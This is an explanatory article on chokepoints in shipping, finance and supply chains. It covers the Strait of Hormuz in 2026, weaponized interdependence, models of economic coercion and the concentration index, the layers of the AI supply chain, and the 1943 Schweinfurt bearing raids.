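# Chokepoints in supply chains and institutions as means of influencing powerful technology

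## What a chokepoint is

A chokepoint is a place in a transport route, a supply chain or an institution that many activities must pass through and that few parties control. The word traditionally meant a narrow passage at sea, such as a strait or a canal. Economists, political scientists and officials now also use it for factories, payment networks and licensing offices, because whoever controls one can influence the people who depend on it. Governments, companies and campaigners have tried to use chokepoints to steer powerful technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). If they can set the rules at a place that all users of a technology depend on, they do not have to persuade each user.

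The standard example of a chokepoint is the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. It is 29 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, and ships keep to one inbound and one outbound channel, each two miles wide. Tankers carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day through it in 2025, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, according to the International Energy Agency's factsheet *Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Pipelines could have carried only 3.5 to 5.5 million of those barrels by another route, and liquefied natural gas from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had no other route to world markets. In the factsheet, last updated in February 2026, the agency judged lasting disruptions unlikely.

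At the end of that month the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and shipping through the strait collapsed. Flows averaged about 3 million barrels a day from March to May, according to The National's *IEA says $40bn spent on pipelines will not end Gulf's Strait of Hormuz dependence* (2026). More than 4 billion people live in countries that get over 30% of their oil through Hormuz, according to IEA figures in News' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026).

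### Three tests

The Strait of Hormuz is a chokepoint because many ships must pass through it, few states control it, and nobody can bypass it quickly at a bearable cost. A place that lacks any one of these features may still be busy or fragile, but controlling it gives little power over others.

Alternative routes are easy to overlook. On a map, the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, looks much like the Strait of Hormuz. After attacks on ships in the Red Sea, oil traffic through the Bab el-Mandeb fell from 9.3 million barrels a day in 2023 to 4.1 million in 2024, according to EIA (2026), the US government's energy statistics office. Over the same period, oil traffic around the southern tip of Africa rose from 6.2 to 9.3 million barrels a day. The EIA counts flows and does not trace cargoes, so these figures only suggest that the oil was rerouted. But gas carriers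 left the strait altogether, and gas traffic around Africa more than tripled. Shippers accepted a slower and more expensive route, which left the attackers with much less power over the oil trade than one would guess from a map.

Exporters can usually find a way around a chokepoint, given enough time. By October 2026 about 40% of the crude leaving the Gulf avoided Hormuz, according to estimates by the tracking firm Kpler in The Daily Upside's *Middle East Oil Flows Surpass Prewar Levels*. Gulf states are building or considering another $40 billion of pipelines, which could add about $2 to the cost of each exported barrel. If they finish them all, importers cut demand and producers elsewhere pump more, the IEA expects that about 2 million barrels a day would still have to pass through the strait in 2035. So Iran's hold over oil was tight in the spring of 2026, looser by the autumn, and may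 be slight in ten years, though the IEA warns that the new routes could also be attacked. Qatar's gas has no comparable alternative in prospect, so the strait can be much more of a chokepoint for gas than for oil.

Control of a chokepoint is also a matter of degree. Neither Iran nor the United States seems to fully control passage through the Strait of Hormuz, though both claim to. Iran set up a Persian Gulf Strait Authority in May 2026 and says that it controls passage. Outlook India's *Strait of Hormuz Shipping Crisis* (2026) reported that the acting US Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told senators in November that the United States does. Some ships cross along the Omani coast without Iran's permission, while others take Iran's route and follow its rules. Traffic in early November was still about 65% below its prewar level.

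A bottleneck, unlike a chokepoint, is scarce capacity that nobody is withholding. Drought, for example, delayed energy shipments through the Panama Canal in 2023. In 2026 the Gulf had both a chokepoint and a bottleneck. Total oil shipments from the region had recovered by October, but shipments of refined fuels stayed below half their prewar level. Refineries able to process 6 million barrels a day stood idle, some because of war damage and some, in Kuwait, because too few tankers would come for the fuel. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether someone could end the shortage by giving permission. Iran could have let more tankers through the strait, but no official's permission could have repaired the damaged refineries.

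Some definitions are broader. The Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* states that "not every constraint or vulnerability is a chokepoint", but it counts concentrated points whose disruption does damage far away, and so gives drought and water scarcity their own category. That definition suits a planner who wants to keep goods moving, but it is too broad for someone who wants to change another party's behaviour, because nobody can offer to lift a drought in return for a concession.

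A large market share does not by itself make an input a chokepoint either. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) reserves the term for inputs where the controlling country has a dominant share in the target's economy and the target can hardly find a substitute. It argues that a country controlling 95% of an input can more or less dictate terms, while at 85% the target has enough of an alternative to resist, because power depends on what the target would lose by refusing, not on how much the supplier sells. It considers most threats to cut off supply weak.

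### From Hirschman to "weaponized interdependence"

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the idea its first theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which studied how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. Leverage here means the ability to change another party's decision, not just to hurt it. Hirschman argued that trade can benefit both sides and still give one power over the other, because one may need the trade far more. A government can therefore steer its trade so that a break would hurt its partners more than itself, which he called the influence effect.

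The economist Barry Eichengreen recalled in 2026 that the book received one brief summary in a political science journal and almost no citations. Its measure of the economic power of nations survived as the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which economists now use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Harvard's David Yang and Princeton's Ernest Liu recently tested Hirschman's predictions and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025).

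Hirschman asked how one country comes to depend on another, while the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) looked at whole networks in *Weaponized Interdependence*. Finance, communications and production run through networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Hubs grow because newcomers prefer to join where most others already are, and leaving a hub makes sense only if many others leave at the same time.

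SWIFT, the service through which banks send one another payment instructions, grew in this way. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973 because telex was slow and insecure, and because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the bank later called Citibank. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used SWIFT. Its founders wanted cheaper and safer messages, but they also unintentionally created a network from which governments could shut banks out.

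Farrell and Newman call the exploitation of such hubs weaponized interdependence. Another political scientist, Drezner (2020), defines it in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* as a condition in which an actor can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. It works through two effects. The chokepoint effect is the power to limit or penalise other people's use of a hub. (Elsewhere "chokepoint" usually means the hub itself, as it does from here on.) The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everybody else, is the power to learn from what passes through the hub. Britain had both powers before the First World War. Through London's trade, finance and insurance business, British planners could see where strategic goods were going, and the government drew up plans to use its near monopoly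 of communications to disrupt enemy economies.

Having the hub on home soil is not enough, because a government also needs laws that let it give orders to the hub's operators. Farrell and Newman find that in financial messaging the United States, acting with its allies, could both monitor other countries and cut them off. On the internet it could monitor them, but no U.S. institution had the power to make companies cut them off.

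Their main opponents were liberal scholars of international relations, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected several competing hubs and thought power would gradually even out. Farrell and Newman reply that the important networks have become more lopsided, though they accept that this may change in the longer term. Their argument also does not cover ordinary commodity markets, which have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. Power has since evened out somewhat, but in a more hostile way than liberals expected. In a later essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell describes a United States that must defend itself against other powers with chokepoints of their own.

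### Four uses

Besides denying passage and watching traffic, a controller (the party able to close, watch or set terms at a chokepoint) can let people through on conditions or charge them. Iran has done all four at Hormuz. A ship that wants Iran's permission anchors off the Iranian coast and enters its details on the strait authority's website, so Iran learns who is moving what. Officials then check the ship for links to the United States or Israel. If it passes, the owner pays a toll for a permit and a compulsory premium to an Iranian insurer. This account comes from *이란, 호르무즈 통행료 징수 중…암호화폐로 '위장 보험료' 받아*, a November 2026 report by the Korean broadcaster SBS that draws on the Gulf business publication AGBI. Ships that break the rules risk fines, detention or confiscation, according to MarineLink's *Iran Tightens Enforcement of Strait of Hormuz Transit Rules* (August 2026). Hindustan Times'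 *Iran expands Strait of Hormuz blacklist to tugboats* reports that the authority had blacklisted 266 vessels by late November. An Iranian lawmaker said that ships from India, China, Iraq and Qatar were exempt.

Charging for passage through a strait and setting conditions on it often pay better than closing it, because a closed strait earns nothing and gives everybody a reason to build pipelines. Iran's economy minister, an interested party, forecast $10 billion in revenue from one of the insurers alone. Shipowners get a poor bargain, since only 16 of the 79 Iranian attacks on merchant ships since the blacklist came out in August hit ships on it. They keep paying because the other route, the southern passage, looks worse. It took 63 of the 88 projectile strikes since July.

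### Controller, firms that must pass, and target

The target is the party whose behaviour the controller wants to change, and it is often not the party at the chokepoint. For example, an Iranian trading company may have an account at a European bank. The US Treasury wants Iran's government to change its nuclear policy. It cannot give orders to the trading company, and it may have little authority over the bank's offices in Europe. But the bank also makes payments in dollars, and for those it needs banks in New York, which must obey American law. So the Treasury puts the trading company on a sanctions list and warns foreign banks that they may lose access to dollars if they serve it. The bank's dollar business is worth more than one client's fees, so it closes the account.

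The Treasury is the controller here, Iran's government is the target, and the bank is a firm that must pass through the chokepoint. The bank is also a gatekeeper, a private party that can withhold cooperation others need. The trading company loses its account, although the sanctions may never have been aimed at its own conduct. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, some perhaps with no American presence. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

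Gatekeepers can supply information as well as refuse service. Clayton and colleagues cite US pressure on the bank HSBC to disclose transactions linked to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. At Hormuz, the pressure passes through more intermediaries. Iran has blacklisted the tugboats that tow damaged tankers and put out their fires, although the tug crews and most tanker owners have no quarrel with Iran. One risk analyst in Hindustan Times' *Iran Is Now Attacking the Fleet of Tugboats Keeping Hormuz Open* thinks Iran hopes to make shipping through the strait costlier and more dangerous.

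A firm can also face two controllers at once. Both Iranian insurers that SBS names are under US sanctions, so a shipowner who buys safe passage from Iran risks trouble with the US Treasury. US sanctions also make it hard for Iran to spend the tolls. Shipowners pay partly in cryptocurrency and Chinese digital money to avoid scrutiny by Western banks, but Tether, the largest issuer of dollar-linked digital tokens, has frozen Iran-linked holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

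### The layers that AI depends on

AI reaches its users through a series of layers, and each might contain a chokepoint. Chips start as minerals. The IEA finds that China dominates the processing of 19 of 20 minerals it considers strategic for energy, over half of which face export restrictions, according to Trend's *Gulf countries weigh $40 billion pipeline network to avoid Hormuz* (2026). That list only partly overlaps with the minerals chipmakers need. Factories then need chipmaking machines, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the ones that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Taiwan's factories lead in producing the most advanced chips, including AI chips, which are designed for the calculations that train and run AI models. Companies install these in data centres, which supply computing power, or compute. Developers use the compute to train models, then often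 reach customers through cloud platforms, app stores and payment firms that can turn them away. Some layers pass the three tests better than others. Nobody has a substitute for ASML's machines, whereas a customer refused by one data centre can often go to another.

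## How control of an input becomes power over its users

The idea that a country with 95% of an input can dictate terms, while one with 85% often cannot, comes from a formal model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026). In the model, a dominant country supplies something to foreign firms and wants something from them in return. In the paper's main example, banks worldwide use the dominant country's payment and settlement services, and each also has a domestic service that can do part of the same job.

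### Complying or doing without

The controller has no legal authority over a foreign bank, so it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the bank accepts, it does what the controller asks and keeps access to every service. If it refuses, it does nothing it dislikes, but it loses the controller's service and has to manage with the domestic one. Economists call the value of the business with access the inside option, and the value of the business without access the outside option. The bank accepts when

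V − T ≥ V₀

where V is the inside option, T is the cost to the bank of doing what the controller asks, and V₀ is the outside option.

Suppose the bank earns $100 million a year with access and would earn $70 million without it. It will accept any demand that costs it up to $30 million and refuse one that costs $35 million. That $30 million difference is the controller's power over the bank. The cost can be a payment or a lost client, as with the Iranian trading company, and a demand that costs the bank little may be worth a great deal to the controller.

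This gives a controller a reason to pressure firms rather than their governments. A bank deciding whether to give in considers its own costs but ignores what happens to its country's payment system if every other bank gives in too, while a government might consider both. However, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026) argues that a government can pressure domestic firms that the controller cannot reach directly, so the best mix of firms and governments to target depends on the case.

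The controller of an input can gain power over its users by making access more valuable or by making the loss of access more harmful. Low prices do both. A company that wanted only profit would charge more for an input that foreigners struggle to replace, but a government that wants power may subsidise it, because cheap exports win customers and keep foreign competitors too small to be good alternatives later. Clayton and colleagues suggest that a country like China can gain from subsidising its manufacturers for this reason. The controller's demands can also weaken the alternatives. When the United States pressed European governments and firms to stop using Huawei's 5G equipment, each customer that dropped out made the equipment less attractive to the rest, including some in countries that the United States could not press directly.

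Threats are stronger when they cover several inputs at once. In the model in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), the controller does best by threatening to withdraw everything it can if the target breaks any one condition. China's Belt and Road lending programme works a bit like this. It packages loans with infrastructure and manufactured goods, and a government that defaults on the loan may lose all three.

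The same comparison applies when a controller refuses to buy, but the target's outside option then depends on finding other customers. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, give the example of Western sanctions on Russian oil and gas, which did less damage because China and India were ready to buy.

The most powerful threats are hard to observe because, if the target gives in, nobody cuts anything off and the trade statistics look normal. Anyone who wants to measure power has to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

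### What it costs to replace a supplier

Clayton and colleagues make that estimate with a standard tool of trade economics. Think of everything that a country's firms buy from abroad in one sector as a basket, with products from several supplying countries in it. If the controller withholds its products, firms have to put together an equally useful basket from what is left. The cost of doing so goes up by a factor of

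(1 / (1 − w))^(1 / (s − 1))

Here w is the controller's share of spending on the basket before the cut-off, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and s is the elasticity of substitution between suppliers, which measures how easily buyers replace one supplier's product with another's. If s is 6, a 1% rise in one supplier's price relative to the others leads buyers to cut their relative purchases from it by about 6%. The formula holds only if s is greater than 1.

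In this kind of model, the basket's price, P, raised to the power 1 − s, is a sum with one term per supplier, and each term's fraction of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending. Removing the controller leaves a fraction 1 − w of the sum, so P_new^(1 − s) = (1 − w) × P^(1 − s). Solving for P_new / P gives the formula.

This price, which no shop quotes, measures in money how much worse off buyers are when they have a poorer choice of suppliers and the remaining suppliers charge the same as before.

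Clayton and colleagues set s at 6 for goods and 1.78 for finance, because banks and firms find it much harder to switch between financial services than between goods. If the controller has 90% of the basket, 1 / (1 − 0.9) is 10. For goods, the exponent is 1 / 5, so the factor is 10 to the power 0.2, or about 1.6. For finance, the exponent is 1 / 0.78, or about 1.28, so the factor is about 19. Other shares give the following factors.

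| Controller's share of the basket | Goods (s = 6) | Finance (s = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 8 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 11 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 19 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 47 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 370 |

The figures in the finance column are rough because elasticities are hard to estimate. The 1.78 used there blends an estimate of 1.6 for financial services with one of 2.2 for insurance. With a 90% share, an elasticity of 1.6 gives a factor of 46, and 2.2 gives about 7. Finance comes out far ahead of goods in both cases, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

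A 19-fold increase in the price of foreign finance raises a target's total costs by much less than 19-fold, because most countries spend little on it. Suppose foreign finance makes up 2.5% of what a country's firms spend on inputs, and the controller supplies 90% of it. In a simple calculation where firms keep spending the same share of their budget on each basket of inputs, total input costs rise by about 8%. Under the paper's assumptions about how output depends on inputs, that cuts profits by about a quarter. If the controller instead supplied 90% of foreign goods, those goods would have to make up about 16% of spending to do the same damage. Large economies are less exposed because they buy more of what they need at home.

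### The last few points of share

The factors in the table grow slowly at first and then very fast because they depend on how much the other suppliers grow in proportion to their own size. When the controller's share drops from 99% to 90%, the others' share rises tenfold, from 1% to 10%. Another tenfold increase would take them to 100%. So, in the simple version of the calculation, the controller loses as much power going from 99% to 90% as it would going from 90% to nothing.

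SUERF's *Geoeconomic Pressure*, a summary of this research for a European forum on money and finance, compares less extreme shares. It reports that a fall in share from 95% to 85% sometimes reduces power as much as a fall from 85% to 50%. The two falls are similar in that the other suppliers' combined share triples in the first and slightly more than triples in the second.

A small alternative supplier can therefore remove much of the controller's power without gaining much itself. If a rival takes 10% of the finance basket from a controller that had 99%, the largest increase the old controller can impose on the basket's effective price falls from 370-fold to 19-fold. The rival could raise the price by only about 14% by withholding its own 10%. A medium-sized country can thus escape one controller without falling under the control of another. Managers who follow the "China + 1" rule of keeping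 at least one supplier outside China are doing this on a small scale.

By the same arithmetic, the last ally to hold out is the most valuable one for the controller to recruit, which probably gives that ally a strong bargaining position. This is partly why Dutch cooperation matters so much in chipmaking.

The calculation assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell the target as much as it wants at the old price. That is reasonable if the controller cuts off one small country, because its orders are tiny next to the world market. It is much less reasonable if the controller cuts off many countries at once, or if the alternative supplier's factories are already full. A rival with 10% of the market cannot quickly supply everyone, so a small alternative protects a few targets much better than it protects all of them.

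### Why a tiny cost can stop a factory

Inputs on which firms spend little tend to matter little in small disruptions, unless substitution between suppliers is very hard. In large disruptions, they can matter a great deal. The economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, writing for the Society for Economic Dynamics, compared electricity production with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of about 3% of US GDP, but losing electricity would harm the economy far more than losing Walmart.

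A different elasticity matters here, the one between the input and everything else that goes into the product. Suppose an input accounts for 16 cents of every $100 a carmaker spends on purchases, and its effective price rises to 370 times its old level. If the carmaker can substitute other inputs for it with an elasticity of 1, total costs rise by about 1%. If every car needs exactly as much of it as before, the 16 cents becomes $59. If the carmaker cannot get the input at any price, it cannot finish the cars that need it.

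Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, are an example of this. Their most valuable use is in the strong permanent magnets that turn electricity into motion. *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions* (Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues, 2026), an IMF working paper, puts rare earths and magnets at about 0.16% of what American car factories spend on inputs, and at under 0.05% for the wider motor vehicle sector. It then simulates an 80% cut in supply. With almost no substitution (an elasticity of 0.015 between rare earths and other inputs), American motor vehicle output falls by about 9%. With easier substitution (an elasticity of 0.8), it falls by 0.07%.

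The same pattern holds for the whole economy. In the low-elasticity case, the United States loses 1.5% of GDP and Japan 1.8%, partly because carmakers buy from and sell to many other industries. In the high-elasticity case, the average loss across six countries is 0.006%. The elasticity of substitution between rare earths and other inputs alone accounts for about 97% of the difference.

These figures depend on an elasticity that nobody has measured well. Bogmans and colleagues chose one value to represent a disruption of less than a year and another to represent an adjustment of more than five years, and they call the exercise a stress scenario, not a forecast. The 9% is not a worst case, because a manufacturer that puts the magnets in every car and cannot redesign its cars would have to cut output by 80% if its magnet supply fell by 80%.

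In their main estimates, Clayton and colleagues apply their model to all goods and non-financial services as a single group. They acknowledge that such broad groups can hide narrow inputs that China dominates, such as rare earths. If so, the estimates probably understate Chinese power over industries that need those inputs.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula's biggest omission is how the effects of a cut-off change over time. Clayton and colleagues model the medium run, in which firms can completely rearrange their purchases among existing suppliers but nobody can build a new industry after the cut-off. The first weeks could be much worse than the formula suggests, because firms can't switch suppliers overnight, and later years could be much better.

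Stockpiles also delay a controller's power over a firm. A firm with a year's supply loses nothing for a year by refusing the controller's demands, so its outside option starts out strong and worsens as the stock runs down. Carmakers keep few parts in stock, and Bogmans and colleagues report that the slowdown in Chinese magnet exports in the spring of 2025 hurt them especially badly. New suppliers eventually arrive, but for some inputs this takes a long time. Separating rare earths from one another takes hundreds of processing steps, and a new plant needs permits that take years and specialists who are hard to find. A controller's power over a given target is probably greatest after the stocks run out and before the substitutes arrive, but the formula gives only one number for the whole period.

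The estimates also omit indirect dependence. American firms that buy from Vietnam, for example, may be buying Chinese parts inside Vietnamese products.

Finally, the model leaves out the controller's own losses. The controller threatens one small bank at a time and would lose practically nothing by excluding it, but it could lose much more by cutting off a whole country. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) estimates the imbalance that Hirschman described, in which a break hurts one partner more than the other. Using a table of trade between 80 economies and 50 industries, it simulates a halt in trade between each pair of countries and estimates what each side would lose if the break came today. The simulation holds prices fixed. Buyers who lose a supplier turn to their remaining suppliers, but some of the lost trade is not replaced.

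If two countries stopped trading, one side in the median pair would lose more than four times as much as the other, as a share of its economy. Only about one pair in seven is close to balanced. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less from either break. Differences in size explain most of the imbalance, because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy. Trade deficits hardly matter, and the United States comes out as the more powerful side against China despite buying far more from it than it sells.

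But a lopsided ratio of losses does not by itself give the controller leverage. The losses in these simulations range from catastrophic to negligible, and a country that would lose ten times as much as its partner may still lose so little that it has no reason to change its policy. The controller's own loss, even if smaller, can also be more than its demand is worth. A government might accept losing 1% of its economy to stop a war, but is unlikely to do so for a minor trade concession, and the target knows this.

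The loss from withholding an input also falls on particular people. The political economist Frieden (2026), in *Comment*, a response to Clayton and colleagues' survey of the field, points out that the controller's own exporters may make good profits on an input the target badly needs. They will lobby against withholding it, and the target will believe the threat only if it thinks the controller's government can withstand them. Clayton and colleagues suggest that reputation partly solves this problem. A controller that deals with many targets may carry out a threat against one at a loss so that the others take the next threat seriously.

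Frieden adds that if the target country's army is blocking the concession, sanctions that hurt consumers may change nothing, however large the total loss. Tying military aid to the concession might work much better, since the army would then have something to lose. The model cannot represent this difference because it treats a firm or a government as a single decision-maker comparing two totals.

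### Why a controller may gain by holding back

If a small alternative destroys much of a controller's power, targets have a strong reason to build one before they need it. In the earlier example of the imaginary bank, the bank's government knows that the controller will demand the full $30 million and leave the bank with $70 million. It also knows that the domestic service stays small and inefficient because the country's banks use the foreign one. If the government banned the foreign service, the domestic one would gain users and improve, and the bank might earn $80 million. So the government bans the foreign service, and the controller gets nothing.

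Now suppose the controller promises in advance to take no more than a tenth of what the bank earns with access, and everybody believes it. The bank keeps $90 million, which its government prefers to $80 million, and the controller collects $10 million, more than it would have without the promise.

Clayton and colleagues prove a version of this. In their basic model, each government's best response to an unrestrained controller is to cut its banks off from the controller's service entirely. These countries end up worse off than if nobody could make threats, partly because each country that leaves makes the global service less useful for the rest. If the controller can commit itself to taking something, but little enough that the other countries stay, both sides gain. Taking slightly less than everything would not be enough to keep them.

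They see the IMF and the World Trade Organization as institutions through which the United States and other powerful countries made a believable promise not to exploit their position too aggressively. Frieden agrees that the postwar institutions reassured other countries in this way, and adds that the Trump administration seems to think the arrangement does not serve American interests well enough.

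There is decent evidence that pressure leads those affected to develop alternatives. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) found that China's 2010 restrictions on rare earth exports set off a surge of innovation in other countries. After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which Clayton and colleagues credit with blunting the financial sanctions of 2022. They also used language models to analyse earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by doing more research at home. The Gulf states' new pipelines are a similar reaction to events at Hormuz. Evidence that restraint keeps customers from leaving is much harder to find, because one would have to count the alternatives that nobody built.

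The proof also needs strong assumptions. A single controller faces no rival offers and moves last, after all the other governments have permanently fixed their policies. These governments are numerous, identical and good at predicting what the controller will do. Prices never change, and in the basic version the controller wants only money. A more general version relaxes several of these assumptions. In that version, complete separation is an extreme case, and how much the controller gains from restraint depends on how strongly other countries respond to it.

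The hardest assumption to satisfy seems to be that the promise is binding. Once other countries have let their domestic services decline, the controller would gain by breaking its promise and demanding the full $30 million. Governments that expect this will build alternatives whatever the controller says. The argument also assumes that the controller cares about keeping its power. A controller that expects to lose its position within a few years anyway, or that faces a crisis it considers more important than anything later, may reasonably use the chokepoint while it still can.

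A controller that nobody trusts to hold back can still offer rewards instead of threats. A reward makes complying more valuable without changing the target's outside option, so Clayton and colleagues expect it to give targets less reason to build alternatives. But the controller has to give something up each time the target complies, whereas a threat that works requires no immediate sacrifice.

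## How chokepoints are found, and why the search goes wrong

A controller's power depends on what its target could do without it, and nobody can observe that until a cut-off happens. People who search for chokepoints therefore map who supplies what, measure how concentrated each market is, or look for organisations that many others deal with. These methods do find real chokepoints, but they record how firms buy in normal times, not what firms could do after a cut-off.

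### Mapping suppliers

The most direct way to find chokepoints is to list the steps in making a product, the inputs to each step, and the makers of each input. The Supply Chain Explorer, an online tool from a research group at Georgetown University, does this for advanced chips. It shows each input's role in manufacturing, its relative value and complexity, and each country's share of the market. Users can highlight the inputs that come from only a few countries.

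In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin used the Explorer to look for chokepoints that rarely make the news. The Austrian company EV Group makes 83% of the tools that align and bond wafers, the silicon discs that factories turn into chips. Firms in the United States make about 90% of rapid thermal processing tools, which several steps of chipmaking need. Japan has 88% of the market for wafer handlers.

These three shares are similar, but the Japanese one probably gives much less power. Market share measures current sales, which are a poor guide to who could sell a product next year. The Explorer describes wafer handlers as relatively simple, and firms in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China already make some. Lin suggests they could make more if they had to.

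Any map of a supply chain is also incomplete. Firms usually know their own suppliers but often know much less about their suppliers' suppliers. South Korea has one of the world's largest chip industries, yet its government began investigating 14 chipmaking materials and types of equipment that rely heavily on the Middle East only after the war with Iran had started, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. One worry was bromine, 90% of which South Korea imported from Israel.

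### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) turns a whole market into one number. Take each supplier's share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = a² + b² + c² + …

Rare earth mining is an easy example. China mined 69.2% of the world total in 2025, the United States 13.1% and Australia 7.4%, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the AI supply chain. The squares of these shares add up to about 5,015. Smaller producers, none larger than Australia, share the other 10.3% and can add at most 63. Akimitsu's own figure is 5,054, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by 5,054 gives about 2, so the market is as concentrated as one with two equal suppliers.

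The result depends on how the analyst defines the market. China processes about 90% of rare earths, and that share alone adds 8,100 to the index for the processing stage. Measuring only the mines would underestimate China's position. Akimitsu finds the same pattern for every mineral with figures for both stages, including copper, cobalt and graphite.

The choice of what counts as one supplier matters just as much. For developers of frontier AI models, Akimitsu reports a very low HHI of about 490 in 2025. But Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones 68, so counting each country as a single supplier gives an HHI above 4,000. The lower figure is right for a company choosing between developers, but the higher one is more useful to someone worried that a government might give orders to all the developers in its territory.

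Akimitsu accepts that an index can mislead when analysts define a market too broadly, but argues that this does not affect the steps he measures, because users cannot substitute around them. That may well be right for ASML's machines. As a general defence, though, it assumes that users have no substitutes, which a search for chokepoints is meant to test. Japan's 88% share of wafer handlers gives an HHI of at least 7,744, far above the figure for rare earth mines, though the handlers look easier to replace.

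The HHI also responds too little to changes in a dominant supplier's share. When that share falls from 95% to 85%, the supplier's contribution to the index falls by only about a fifth, from 9,025 to 7,225. In the previous section's calculation for finance, the same fall cuts the largest price increase from 47-fold to 11-fold.

Finally, the HHI measures concentration in only one layer of a supply chain at a time. Six large companies distribute helium internationally, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. If they split the market equally, its HHI would be 1,667, which is below the American threshold. But about a third of the world's helium came from a single industrial complex in Qatar, so a customer that bought from several distributors could still have depended on that complex.

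### Looking for hubs in a network

Network analysis is meant to catch such indirect connections. In the largest attempt so far for AI, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 developers of AI models and searched Google month by month for news of the developers' deals since November 2022. A language model then read more than 13,000 documents and recorded who supplied, funded or worked with whom. After cleaning, the network had 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links. The researchers checked 50 links by hand and confirmed 45 in every detail, found an error in one and could not verify the other four.

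A network like this can show supply routes that market shares don't. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has used OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud service. Anyone trying to cut ByteDance off from these models would have to consider Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

Which organisations look most important depends on the measure. Google has the most links, and NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, reaches the most organisations within two steps. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC ranks first on a measure of how far upstream each organisation sits, followed by Groq, a much smaller chip company, and Crusoe, which builds data centres. To look for chokepoints, Cen and colleagues used software to sort the organisations into clusters whose members have more links with each other than chance would produce, although over half of all links ran between clusters. They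 then counted each organisation's partners outside its cluster. Google had the most, with 574, followed by OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

ASML appears in none of these rankings, although no advanced chip factory can do without its machines. It sells to a handful of chipmakers, and the search began with model developers, whose deals with cloud companies and investors are much more widely reported. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is best near the large developers and that it leaves out private deals.

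More complete data would solve only part of this problem. A link shows that two organisations do business, but not how hard it would be for either to replace the other. A company with one irreplaceable product and five customers will score low on almost any measure that counts partners. Cen and colleagues also calculate an HHI for AI hardware from each company's share of the links. It comes to about 540 on the usual scale, which competition authorities would consider low, even though the layer includes ASML's monopoly. Cen and colleagues expect that shares of revenue would give a higher figure.

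### Ball bearings in 1943

None of these methods can show what people will do once they have lost a supplier. American planners choosing bombing targets in Germany in 1943 had to guess, and they guessed wrong about ball bearings. Tanks, aircraft engines and machine tools all needed bearings, and plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. The planners expected that destroying these plants would cripple war production.

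About 200 bombers attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943. By September, output there had fallen to 35% of its earlier level. A second large raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but German defences shot down about 60 American bombers and damaged well over 100 more. The Americans could not sustain such losses, and did not attack the town again for four months.

After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey went through the industry's records and questioned German officials. In its 1945 summary report on the European war, it found no evidence that the attacks on bearings had any measurable effect on essential war production. Firms had drawn on large stocks. The government had put one official in charge of the recovery, with first claim on workers and materials, and had scattered production over many sites. The bombs had damaged buildings more than the machines inside them.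 Engineers had redesigned equipment to use other types of bearings wherever they could. By the autumn of 1944, bearing production was back to its level before the raids.

The economist Mancur Olson, in a 1962 article on the choice of bombing targets and in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), argued that the planners should have asked how much Germany would lose by giving up the least important uses of bearings and replacing the rest. They asked instead whether Germany needed bearings. It did, but it did not lose all of them, and it could choose which uses to give up. In Olson's view, only some uses of a product are essential, not the product as a whole.

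Olson's main example was Britain's food supply. Before the First World War Britain imported about four-fifths of its wheat, and in late 1916 the head of the German naval staff calculated that submarines could force Britain to make peace within five months. Britain ploughed up pasture, milled more of each grain into flour, organised ships into convoys and later rationed food, and despite hardship it did not give in.

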